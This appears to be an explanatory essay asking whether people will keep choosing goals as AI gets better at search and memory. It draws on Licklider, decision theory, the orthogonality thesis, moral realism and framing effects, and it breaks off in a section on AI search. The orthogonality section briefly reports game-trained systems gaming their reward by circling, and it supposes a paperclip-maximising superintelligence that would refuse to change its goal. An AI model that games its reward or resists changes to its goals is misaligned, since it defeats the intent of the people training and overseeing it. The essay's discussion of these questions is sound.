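# Will humans keep setting the goals as AI gets better at search and memory?

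## What is the difference between setting a goal and searching for a way to reach it?

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to form a close partnership. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would do the routine work in between, such as turning hypotheses into testable models, running the models against data, simulating, calculating and plotting graphs. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much more than this routine work, so it is an open question whether that division will last.

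Licklider had a little evidence for it. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he counted as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting, teaching an assistant how to plot. To compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting figures, because no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was his only subject, and he knew the sample was inadequate.

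He also wrote that clerical feasibility had shaped his choices of what to attempt "to an embarrassingly great extent". A researcher who drops a question because the plotting would take a month is choosing goals partly by how long the routine work takes. Machines that do this work quickly can therefore change what people aim at, even if no machine ever proposes a goal.

In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines alone might one day dominate thinking, which would make their partnership with people temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military problem-solving on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. One of his two main aims was for computers to help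 formulate technical problems, because he thought people could not formulate many of them unaided.

### The parts of a decision

"Setting the goals" covers several jobs, which a family trip can illustrate. Suppose a family wants to spend a weekend with a grandmother who lives 600 kilometres away.

| Term | Meaning | In the family's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Something people pursue for its own sake | Time with the grandmother |
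| Instrumental goal | Something people pursue because it serves another goal | Reaching her town by Friday evening |
| Representation | The description of a problem that fixes which options, causes and outcomes people consider | "How do we get to her?", with roads, trains and flights as the options |
| Memory (retrieval) | Storing information and finding the relevant part of it when it is needed | Recalling that roadworks closed the motorway last summer |
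| Search | Generating and comparing possible options or solutions | Comparing the routes, trains and flights |
| Criterion | The rule that ranks options as better or worse | The cheapest way to arrive before dinner |
| Judgement | Deciding how much outcomes matter and which trade-offs to accept | Deciding whether a good night's sleep for the children is worth another 150 euros |

Judgement is easy to confuse with prediction. The family can predict that the night train will cost 150 euros more and that the children will probably sleep on it, and they can check both predictions afterwards. Whether the sleep is worth the money is a judgement, which they would still have to make even with a better timetable. A goal is instrumental if it loses its point when the goal behind it is dropped. For example, if the grandmother cancels, the family no longer has a reason to reach her town by Friday.

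Now somebody asks whether she could come to them instead. Comparing routes would not have turned up that option, because the question "how do we get to her?" left it out. The family has changed its representation of the problem, but its final goal is the same. Representational work, or framing a problem, means building, choosing and changing representations.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, a paper on how companies choose their strategies, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) describe search as trying out alternatives until one is good enough. They take this idea from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. The searcher therefore needs a criterion for what counts as good enough, and that criterion has to come from outside the search.

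The branch of AI known as planning makes this dependence explicit. In The Gradient's *When AI Plans Ahead* (2019), four IBM researchers describe the classical version, using baking a cake as one example. Somebody first lists the facts that can be true or false, such as "have flour" and "have milk". A state assigns true or false to every fact. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which change some of the facts. For example, buying flour makes "have flour" true, and mixing the two ingredients requires having both. The program receives a starting state and a goal state and looks for a series of actions that leads from one to the other. A better planner will find that series sooner, but it has no step for checking whether anyone wants a cake. The researchers also remarked, three years before ChatGPT came out, that the science of solving well-formulated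 problems was ahead of the science of formulating them, which still relied heavily on human experts.

Let *A* be the set of options, *f* the prediction of what each option leads to, and *u* the criterion, written as a score for each outcome. Search looks for an option *a* in *A* that makes *u*(*f*(*a*)) high. The representation fixes *A* and determines which causes and outcomes *f* covers. Memory supplies the facts that go into *A* and *f*. Judgement sets the weights inside *u*, and the final goal is whatever *u* was supposed to measure. Faster search finds higher-scoring options without changing *u*. In practice, people often revise what they want when they learn what they can get, as Licklider's admission about clerical work suggests.

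### How a change of representation works

Representation is the least familiar of these terms. Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy at the University of Michigan who wrote the 2024 paper with two co-authors, likes to explain it with the story of Merrill Lynch, the Wall Street firm. In a podcast interview, Thriving on Overload's *Felipe Csaszar on AI in strategy, AI evaluations of startups, improving foresight* (2026), he said the firm's big idea was to see how good a bank would look if it were like a supermarket.

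The details come from *Evolution Cum Agency* (Gavetti and Menon, 2016), which draws on company documents and mainly on the transcript of a two-day meeting in April 1940. Charles Merrill had made his fortune on Wall Street, left in the 1930s and turned his attention to Safeway, a grocery chain, before returning to lead a troubled brokerage. Brokers then served the wealthy from expensive offices, and their pay depended on how much their clients traded. Merrill told his staff that he was "truly a grocery man at heart" and described the brokerage as a chain store, with many branches, low prices and the same treatment for every customer. Seeing it this way led him to options that Wall Street was not considering: middle-class customers, the lowest commission that the New York Stock Exchange allowed, small and modest offices, and brokers on a fixed salary.

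Merrill distrusted hunches, including his own, so he tested the new picture by hiring a consultant, Ted Braun, to survey customers and analyze the costs of one branch in Los Angeles. He wanted to know whether people who buy shares care about the same things as people who buy groceries, and whether a large network would be cheaper to run. Much of the detailed strategy came out of that work. Merrill at first resisted paying brokers a salary, but Braun persuaded him. Years later, Merrill conceded that this had been the most important policy of all.

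Merrill's final goal, in the table's terms, hardly changed. He wanted a profitable firm both before and after the supermarket idea, and *Fortune* magazine wrote in 1941 that the firm's motives were "completely narrow and selfish". But nearly everything that served the goal changed, including whom to sell to, what to charge and how to pay the staff. So a person who controls the representation can redirect most of what an organisation does without changing its stated purpose. This is one reason why any account of who is in charge should consider who frames the problems as well as who sets the goals.

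Gavetti and Menon caution that Merrill was trying to win over about 70 possibly sceptical brokers, so the transcript may show his reasoning as he wanted them to see it. They also found no sign that he had considered any other comparison, although he had experience of the car business, film distribution and publishing. He searched hard within one representation but, as far as the records show, did not look for others. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim think that AI could make searching among representations almost effortless. A language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, needs only a new instruction to re-imagine a bank as a spa or a restaurant as a theme park.

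Representations also differ in where they are kept. Csaszar (2018), in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, distinguishes internal, external and distributed ones. An internal representation, like Merrill's picture of the chain store, is in somebody's head and usually comes from experience. An external one is on paper or a screen. Csaszar's standard example is Porter's Five Forces, a business-school framework for assessing how attractive an industry is. Writing a framework down frees working memory for other considerations and lets a group look at the same picture.

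In a distributed representation, several people each hold a part, and somebody has to combine the parts. At Merrill Lynch in 1940, for example, Merrill knew groceries, Braun had the survey, and Winthrop Smith, soon to be Merrill's second in command, had worked through the financial projections. Csaszar pointed out in the Thriving on Overload interview that software can now hold some of the parts. This makes it hard to say who framed a problem, because nobody may have seen the whole, and a program may contribute a part that no person has examined.

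### Which of these jobs AI systems do in 2026

Licklider's forecast has dated most in what it says about memory. He expected a person to remember that somebody had done relevant work in 1947 and roughly which journal had printed it. He did not expect computers to store the full text of the scientific literature. Language models now train on trillions of words, and Csaszar said in the interview that no human has read as much. These models also search faster than people and further from what any one person knows.

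Licklider also wanted computers that could take goals as instructions. In 1960, people had to specify each step for a computer, whereas they could give another person a goal and leave the steps open. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, can now take goals. For *At Michigan Ross, Training Students To Leverage Increased Cognition*, Olenick (2026) interviewed Csaszar about a class exercise in which students get 45 minutes to create a new company in a given field, complete with business plan, packaging and advertising campaign. Csaszar recommends that his students install such agents. A student who hands over a task of this size states a goal in a sentence or two and leaves the agent to search for a way to reach it, which includes setting many of the instrumental goals.

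Strategy scholars still describe a split much like Licklider's. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) discuss four levels of strategic reasoning, from forecasting a trend to inventing a new kind of business. AI forecasts, estimates the effects of actions, suggests analogies and recombines ideas. People define the objectives, frame the problems, decide whether an analogy holds, weigh the trade-offs and authorise the commitment. They write that decisions about relevance, risk and action rest with human judgement "at least for now", nearly the same hedge Licklider made 66 years earlier. Csaszar similarly told Olenick that AI is like a consulting firm that generates alternatives, while the client still has to evaluate them, decide and answer for the result. These are informed descriptions of how companies divide the work, but nobody has measured how often the division holds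 in practice.

AI has already started to do one of the jobs Licklider gave to humans, evaluation. According to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the best language model picked the more successful venture in nearly four out of five comparisons, against three out of five for the best human results. The meaning of success was fixed beforehand, so the tournament tested evaluation as prediction, but not the judgement of what should count as success.

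Csaszar, Lee and colleagues keep two things apart that are easy to run together: what an AI system is able to do, and what an organisation gives it the right to decide, which they call delegation. With that distinction in hand, the doubt about Licklider's division of labour breaks up into three questions:

- Does greater ability at search and memory settle what is worth pursuing, or does it only serve goals that come from somewhere else?
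- Will AI systems take over the framing of problems? Some researchers expect so because AI escapes the limits of human working memory. Others doubt it, and much turns on whether AI can acquire research taste, the skill of telling which research problems, approaches and results deserve effort.
- Will people keep the choice of final goals once AI systems can do most of the work around it, and should they?

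## Can better search and memory show what is worth pursuing?

The usual answer is that they cannot do it by themselves, because of how a decision is put together. Decision theory, the branch of applied probability that deals with choices under uncertainty, works with two kinds of number. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, three economists at the University of Toronto, describe them as the probabilities of outcomes, which are a matter of prediction, and the values of their consequences, which are a matter of judgement. The expected value of an option *a* combines the two:

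EV(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *w*(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if somebody chooses *a*, and *w*(*o*) is how much the outcome is worth. The expected value of *a* is the sum of probability times worth over all possible outcomes. Search adds options and memory makes the probabilities more accurate, but the worth of each outcome is a separate input.

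*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives a medical example of the limits of prediction. A machine examines a scan and reports a 66.6% chance that a mass in the patient's liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. At those odds, a biopsy is the better choice if catching a cancer does more than about twice as much good as an unnecessary biopsy does harm. If a sharper scan lowered the chance of cancer to 5%, the good would have to be more than 19 times the harm. The machine can calculate these thresholds and look up how often biopsies go wrong. But neither the scan nor the records show how much pain and worry a patient should accept for a smaller risk of dying.

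### A city chooses between homes and parkland

Suppose a city has one building site and two plans for it. Plan A has 300 homes and 2 hectares of park. Plan B has 200 homes and 5 hectares. Choosing B means giving up 100 homes for 3 more hectares, so the choice turns at 33.3 homes per hectare. People who think a hectare of park is worth more than that should prefer B, and people who think it is worth less should prefer A. (This assumes that each person trades homes for parkland at a constant rate. In practice, the first hectare may matter more than the fifth.)

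Memory can change which plan a councillor chooses. Suppose the city's records show that the developer behind plan A usually builds only 80% of the homes it promises. Plan A would then probably deliver 240 homes, and the turning point would fall to 13.3 homes per hectare. A councillor who thinks a hectare of park is worth 20 homes will switch from A to B because of what she has learned about the developer, even though her view of parks hasn't changed.

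Suppose instead that the developer keeps its promises, and that planning software finds plan C, with 310 homes and 4 hectares. C beats A on both counts. Compared with B, it offers 110 more homes but one less hectare, so C is better than B only if a hectare is worth less than 110 homes. The software then finds plan D, with 320 homes and 6 hectares, which beats all the others on both counts.

| How many homes a person thinks a hectare is worth | Choice between A and B | Choice once C is available | Choice once D is available |
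|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 33.3 | A | C | D |
| Between 33.3 and 110 | B | C | D |
| More than 110 | B | B | D |

At first, the council splits over whether a hectare of park is worth more than 33.3 homes. After the software finds C, only people who value a hectare at more than 110 homes still prefer B. After it finds D, everyone who values both homes and parks agrees on D, although nobody has settled how many homes a hectare is worth. Search can therefore make a disagreement about values matter less to the choice, or not matter at all.

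But the agreement on D depends on criteria that somebody chose beforehand. Suppose D requires demolishing an old market hall. Software that scores plans by homes and hectares will give the hall no value, and a resident who loves it can reject D without making an arithmetic mistake. The city can add the hall to the criteria and run the search again, but only after somebody has decided that the hall matters. Each added criterion also makes it less likely that one plan will win on all of them.

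### Facts settle many everyday goals

Facts matter a good deal in choosing goals. Most everyday goals are means to a further goal, and people can be wrong about whether pursuing one will help achieve the other.

Suppose a councillor insists on 5 hectares because the neighbourhood floods, and an engineer then shows that 2 hectares with a large pond would hold just as much water. The councillor has no reason left to insist on 5. His dispute with the housing campaigners was about drainage, though it looked like a clash of values. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an intelligent agent will "routinely want to change its subgoals in light of new information and insight".

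Many of the goals organisations set, such as sales targets, opening hours and shorter waiting lists, are means to something else. Merrill Lynch used the customer survey and the cost figures to settle much of its strategy without revisiting its aim of making a profit. An AI system that knows more and searches further than people do could rightly correct them about many such goals.

Better search and memory could not correct every goal by supplying facts. If a councillor wants a park because she thinks children should have somewhere to play outdoors, an engineer can tell her how many children live within walking distance and how often they would use it. She may change her mind about the best site or size, but these facts matter to her choice only because she already cares whether children play outdoors.

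### Hume's gap and the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version of this point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Philosophers usually take this to show that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, "4,000 families are waiting for a home" does not entail "the city ought to build more homes". The argument also needs a premise such as "the city ought to house people who need it".

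A bigger memory supplies more facts, including facts about people's moral views. Language models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, so we can use one to learn that most writers on housing think cities ought to house the poor. Those writers may well be right, but the fact that they think so doesn't prove it.

Hume also thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. This claim about motivation is separate from the gap between "is" and "ought", which is about whether one statement follows from another.

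Bostrom builds on the claim about motivation in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently among possible agents. "More or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which includes what search and memory contribute. A brilliant agent could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The LessWrong post *Arguing orthogonality published form* compares the thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but notes that the thesis is narrower because it covers only intelligence and final goals.

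Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how narrowly he defines "intelligence". A man cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day, and he plans his life accordingly. Parfit thought this man was irrational. Bostrom does not need to decide whether he is, because the man may still be excellent at planning.

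The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, not which goals AI systems will have. Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a system a desired goal is easy.

His argument also doesn't depend on Hume being right about motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

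The way developers train AI systems gives the thesis some support. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, in which developers write a reward function, a rule for awarding points, and the system learns to collect as many points as it can. Developers can use the same methods to train a system on almost any reward function, including a pointless one. Some systems trained on video games have learned to score very skilfully by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether every reward function could teach a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If some could not, general ability would put some limits on a system's goals.

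*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation between intelligence and values and calls scenarios that depend on it highly unrealistic. It argues that classical decision theory simply assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. This is a fair warning about the expected-value formula, because writing probability and worth as separate factors does not prove that they are separate in a real mind. Learning something may well affect what a person cares about. But the city's planners still need a rate at which to trade homes for parkland, wherever their views about it came from.

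### Could worth be a matter of fact?

A more fundamental objection comes from moral realists, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes about them. If they are right, *w* in the formula may itself be something a good enough inquirer could discover. There might be a correct number of homes per hectare, or at least a correct range. A councillor who put it at 150 could then be wrong in much the same way as someone who misjudged the height of a building.

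*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree about them. It also argues that a future AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Most specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, favour moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

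Dung replies that an agent can know a fact without being moved by it. A superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly more capable than people, might answer the question "what ought I to do?" better than any human and write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on its answers. It would also have no motive to change its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them.

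A realist can try to close this gap with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. If there are moral truths, if a superintelligence can know them, and if sincere moral judgement always motivates, then it seems that a superintelligence would have to be moral. In the same survey, 41% of the specialists leaned towards internalism and 45% against it. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers hold both views than one would expect from the separate figures.

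Dung answers that internalism is a claim about which judgements count as moral ones. If a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but feels no pull to follow it, a strong internalist will say that she is using moral words without making moral judgements. That description doesn't make her any less clever or any better behaved. The same would be true of a machine that declared killing to be wrong and then killed people.

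The philosopher Peter Railton offers the realist different support. He suggests that learning to respond to the ethical features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths tend to have cognitive deficits as well. If he is right, highly intelligent systems might usually be ethically sensitive. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which says only that exceptions are possible. Dung again replies that skill at moral reasoning is not the same as moral motivation.

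His reply is a good reason not to assume that a clever AI will behave well, but it does not rule out that an AI could find out what is worth pursuing. If realism is true, even an AI that cared nothing for the city could work out the correct rate and tell the councillors, who do care. So an AI's knowledge of what is worth pursuing may be useful to people even if it does not motivate the AI.

Nobody knows how to check an AI system's answer about what is worth pursuing. A city can check a prediction that a developer will build 240 homes by counting them, but it has nothing to count if the system claims that a hectare is worth 70 homes. Mathematicians also settle questions without counting things, as a realist may point out, but they can check each other's proofs, and moral philosophers have no comparable method that both sides of a dispute accept. Some theories tie a person's good more closely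 to facts by defining it as what she would want if she were fully informed, but people can dispute that definition too. Realism may therefore be true without helping much in a search for the right criterion, because the search requires some way of recognising it.

### When cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

Economists have studied how the value of human judgement changes when machines make prediction easy. In textbook models of choice, the decision-maker already knows what every outcome is worth to her. In their 2019 model, Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that people have to work out these payoffs by thinking about them, which takes time, and that only people can do this.

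This small example uses numbers chosen to fit their assumptions. A couple can spend Saturday at home, which is worth 6 to them, or go hiking for the first time. The day is equally likely to be hot or cool. For each kind of weather, the hike is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to them.

Without a forecast or any thought about their own tastes, the hike is worth 5 on average, so they stay at home and get 6. A perfect forecast does not help by itself. If they learn that Saturday will be hot, they still do not know whether they would enjoy hiking in the heat, so they stay at home. Now suppose they have no forecast but can work out their tastes instantly and without effort. They go only if they would enjoy the hike in both kinds of weather, which has a one in four chance, and they get 7 on average. If they have the forecast as well, they go whenever they would enjoy the weather that is coming,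 which is half the time, and they get 8 on average.

| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No judgement | 6 | 6 |
| Free and instant judgement | 7 | 8 |

The forecast is worth 0 to a couple who cannot judge and 1 to a couple who can. Economists call two things complements when more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers the value of the other.

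In the model, prediction and judgement are complements only if judgement is neither too hard nor too easy. Agrawal and colleagues measure how easy judgement is with a score from 0 to 1, which combines the chance of reaching an answer with how much value is lost by waiting. In the hiking example, a perfect forecast is worth nothing at a score of 0.75 or below, because thinking takes so long that the couple would rather stay at home. The forecast's value rises to about 1.17 at a score of 0.94, then falls back to 1 as judgement becomes effortless. People who judge very easily would think through both kinds of weather anyway, so a forecast saves them less.

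The kind of judgement matters too. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish the ability to spot hidden opportunities from the ability to spot hidden costs. For example, a bank that cannot tell which small businesses will repay might turn down most of them, so a loan officer is valuable if she can spot a promising firm it would otherwise refuse. Once software predicts repayment well, the bank lends to many more firms, and she becomes valuable for spotting the hidden problem that should stop a loan. Better prediction therefore raises the value of finding hidden costs and lowers the value of finding hidden opportunities. For someone equally good at both, the overall value of judgement rises only if the risky choice could lose more than twice as much as it could gain, compared with the safe one.

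This doesn't necessarily mean that people will keep choosing the goals. In the 2018 paper, judgement includes anything that nobody can describe to a machine in advance, such as intuition and drawing analogies. If the loan officer notices that a firm's biggest customer is about to go bankrupt, she has noticed a fact rather than chosen a goal. A bank might pay her well for that skill without giving her any say in what the bank is for.

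Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later changed the distinction in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). They separate opportunity judgement, which is seeing where there is something to start or improve, from payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given situation. In their model, better tools always make opportunity judgement more valuable, because people can act more easily on whatever they spot. Better tools make payoff judgement more valuable only if the work succeeds more often with the tool than without it, which is not guaranteed because people put in less effort when they have a good tool.

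The result on opportunities reverses because "opportunity" means something different in each model. In the 2018 model, it is a reason to take a risk that people with a good forecast would often have taken anyway. In the 2025 model, it is a chance to do more work, and the tool does not find these chances for people.

Few studies have measured the two kinds of judgement separately. Agrawal and colleagues mention an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who randomly gave some students in a university debating competition an AI tool. It helped weaker debaters with clarity and stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and rebuttal. This may mean that the tool replaced skill at putting arguments into words and made judgement more valuable. But the experiment did not measure judgement directly, and a debater who chooses a good rebuttal is still pursuing a goal set by the competition, which is to win.

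### When a machine learns to predict people's judgements

These results assume that only people can judge. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues described this as true "at the moment" and explained how that could change. Whenever a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gets another example to learn from. With enough examples, it can predict when a person would object and stop recommending the risky choice in those cases. Prediction then replaces judgement in cases where better prediction used to make judgement more valuable.

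Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar cycle in their 2019 chapter. They argue that cars can drive themselves because engineers can say fairly easily what a car should do in each situation once it has predicted what is happening around it. Common situations are easy to automate because people know the right action. Very rare ones are also easy, in a sense, because nobody knows a better action than a cautious default. People use their judgement in the situations between these extremes. As prediction improves, their judgement becomes worth having in more situations, but this also creates more opportunities to study what they decide and program it into the machine.

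Companies already use this kind of learning to build language models. After the initial training, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the companies use reinforcement learning to train it to give answers that people prefer. Some researchers want to go further and have AI systems learn their goals from human behaviour in general.

Suppose the city trains a system on 20 years of planning votes. The council has usually accepted plans that lose up to 50 homes for each extra hectare of park and rejected plans that lose more than 70. The system infers a rate of about 60 homes per hectare, so it picks B over A and, once C is available, C over B. If it predicts the votes well, the councillors may see little point in voting.

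The system has learned how the council behaved. This does not show that 60 is the right rate, for the reason Hume gave. The council may have been afraid of a powerful landowner or misjudged how many people would use the parks, and a system that learned from its votes would learn those mistakes too. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that real human judgement is biased, unlike the judgement in their model, and left open whether machine prediction would correct the biases or make them worse.

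The formula's measure of worth would still have come from people, but from their earlier choices. If residents began to care more about parks after several hot summers, the system couldn't learn of the change until somebody overruled it. If the council had stopped voting on such plans, the system would have no new votes to learn from.

Agrawal and colleagues name three obstacles to this kind of learning. People may refuse to share the information a machine needs. Workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. And some decisions, such as presidential elections, are too rare to provide enough examples. The decision about the market hall has the same problem. The city has only one, and no earlier vote shows how many homes the council would give up to keep it.

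## Can information and framing change the goals themselves?

Information and framing often change people's goals. The expected-value formula treats the worth of each outcome as fixed, but people revise what they want when they find out what it would take, when they notice an outcome they had left out, and sometimes only because somebody describes the same outcomes in different words. It is harder to say how deep these changes go, because a person can change her mind about a policy, or give a friend different advice from one day to the next, and still want the same things from life.

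### Learning what an end involves

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that nobody can sensibly value an end without considering the means. He used a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork after a house burns down with pigs inside it. They like the pork so much that they keep burning down houses to get more. Their mistake is not in liking pork but in ignoring the loss of the houses when they judge what it is worth.

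Dewey called whatever a person aims at an "end-in-view", meaning a provisional plan that guides what she does next. She should expect to revise it as she learns what it requires and what else it will bring about.

Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon, asks a chatbot about the training, and decides after reading about the night shifts that she would rather be a family doctor. A defender of the formula can say that her final goals never changed, because she always cared about sleep and seeing her friends, and she learned that surgery would leave less time for both. Dewey could answer that she hadn't settled how much sleep she would give up to be a surgeon until she had to choose. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, but a good enough assistant could in principle infer that trade-off from her past choices only if she had settled it before she began deciding.

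The philosopher Henry Richardson described another kind of revision in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Many final goals are too vague to act on, so people make them more specific by adding who, when, where and how. For example, a man who wants to be a good father might decide this means being home for dinner on weekdays while his children are of school age. Anything that satisfies the specific goal also satisfies the vague one. Another man could start from the same vague goal and decide it means earning enough to send his children to university.

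The first man sees being home for dinner as part of being a good father, not as a means to it, so comparing means will not tell him whether he has specified the goal well. Richardson's test is whether the specific goal fits with the person's other commitments and makes sense of them. AI can help with some of this by suggesting specifications he has not thought of and pointing out that dinner at six clashes with the job he has just accepted, but he still has to decide which commitment takes priority.

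When people give an AI agent a vague goal, they also let it decide part of what the goal means. If a couple ask for "a good holiday", the first itinerary they see will already be based on some idea of what makes a holiday good. They may accept that idea without noticing that they could have chosen a different one.

### Outcomes that nobody counts

Changing the representation can bring in an outcome that people care about but had not been weighing. The city's plan D beat every rival because it had the most homes and the most parkland. Suppose a housing officer now adds a third criterion, the number of homes that families on the waiting list can afford to rent.

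| | Homes | Of which low-rent | Hectares of park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 200 | 120 | 5 |
| Plan D | 320 | 20 | 6 |

D is no longer better on every measure. A councillor who thinks a hectare of park is worth 80 ordinary homes should still prefer D if she values a low-rent home up to three times as much as an ordinary one, and B if she values it more than that. Neither plan has changed since she voted for D. She may say, perhaps rightly, that she has always cared about poorer families, but this concern didn't affect her choice until somebody added it to the table.

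Conversely, people can start to pursue whatever is measured. The economist Simon Kuznets drew up the first official estimates of United States national income in 1934, and warned in the same report that they revealed little about the nation's welfare. Governments still came to treat growth in such figures, originally a sign of something people wanted, as a goal in itself, or at least as something to campaign on.

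### The same outcomes in different words

Wording can change people's choices even when the outcomes stay the same. The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). In a classroom questionnaire, they asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

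| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live: 72% chose this | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 200 of 600 people live, then 400 die, so the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. Every option also saves 200 people on average. Yet about three-quarters of the students chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and about three-quarters gambled when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the starting point each wording suggests. "Saved" makes the survivors look like a sure gain, which people tend to hold on to, while "die" makes the victims look like a sure loss, which people will often gamble to avoid.

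Some researchers doubt that the students were inconsistent. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the two descriptions of the certain option differ in meaning.

Even if the original interpretation is right, it doesn't show that the wording changed the students' final goals. Presumably both groups wanted as few deaths as possible. They differed on whether saving 200 lives for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, which that goal doesn't settle. Few people have a considered view on this before somebody asks them, so the wording can influence their answer.

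Framing also affects chatbots' answers, so asking a machine does not avoid the problem. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news report on a recent study, six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in force, but only about 34% of the time when the question presented the same trade-off as new. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind.

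### What would a fully informed person want?

If ignorance distorts what people want, perhaps a person's real good is what she would want if she were fully informed. Philosophers call this a full-information theory. In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who wants to be a lawyer only because he falsely believes it would please his father would lose that desire, so Brandt would not count it as rational.

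In his 1986 version, Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. He puts it this way because the two selves need different things. Someone who already knew Portuguese would not want Portuguese lessons, but she might well want her ignorant self to take them. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

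If one of these theories is right, it seems that better search and memory could find the goal. A machine would supply the facts, and the person's informed reaction would determine the goal. In the mid-1990s, two philosophers raised objections that apply equally to the theories and to this use of machines.

David Sobel questions whether anyone could be fully informed in the way the theories require. To choose between two lives, a person would have to know what each is like to live, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. For example, someone who has lived in several big cities cannot find out what village life is like for a woman who has never known anything else. If someone samples the lives one after another, each will affect how they experience the next. If they forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end, it is hard to see why their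 reaction to suddenly remembering everything should be authoritative.

Connie Rosati asks why a person should care what an informed version of herself would want. Taking in so much information might change her character so much that she would no longer recognise herself in the result, and the advice would in effect come from a stranger. Her original character also affects how she interprets the facts. J. David Velleman had earlier pointed out that the same facts can be presented as statistics, a film or a story, and that each may arouse different desires. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments responded differently to much smaller changes in presentation.

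So a machine that knew everything relevant would still have to choose the order, medium and emphasis of what it told a person, and these choices could affect what she ended up wanting. It might instead predict what her informed self would want, without informing her. But nobody could check that prediction against the informed self, and Rosati's question about why the actual person should defer to it would remain.

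None of this matters much for Lonnie, who would choose water over milk whether he learned about dehydration from a leaflet or a lecture, and whichever fact came first. Information comes closest to settling a goal in cases like his, where the person would make the same choice however they learned the facts. People who take advice from a chatbot can check for this by asking again with the question framed the opposite way. If their preference depends on which version they read, they still have a judgement to make.

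### What AI search puts in front of people

AI systems now determine the order, medium and emphasis of the information a great many people see. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) measured this for Google, which places an answer written by a language model above the usual links on many results pages. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries, so changes in what people search for could not affect the comparison.

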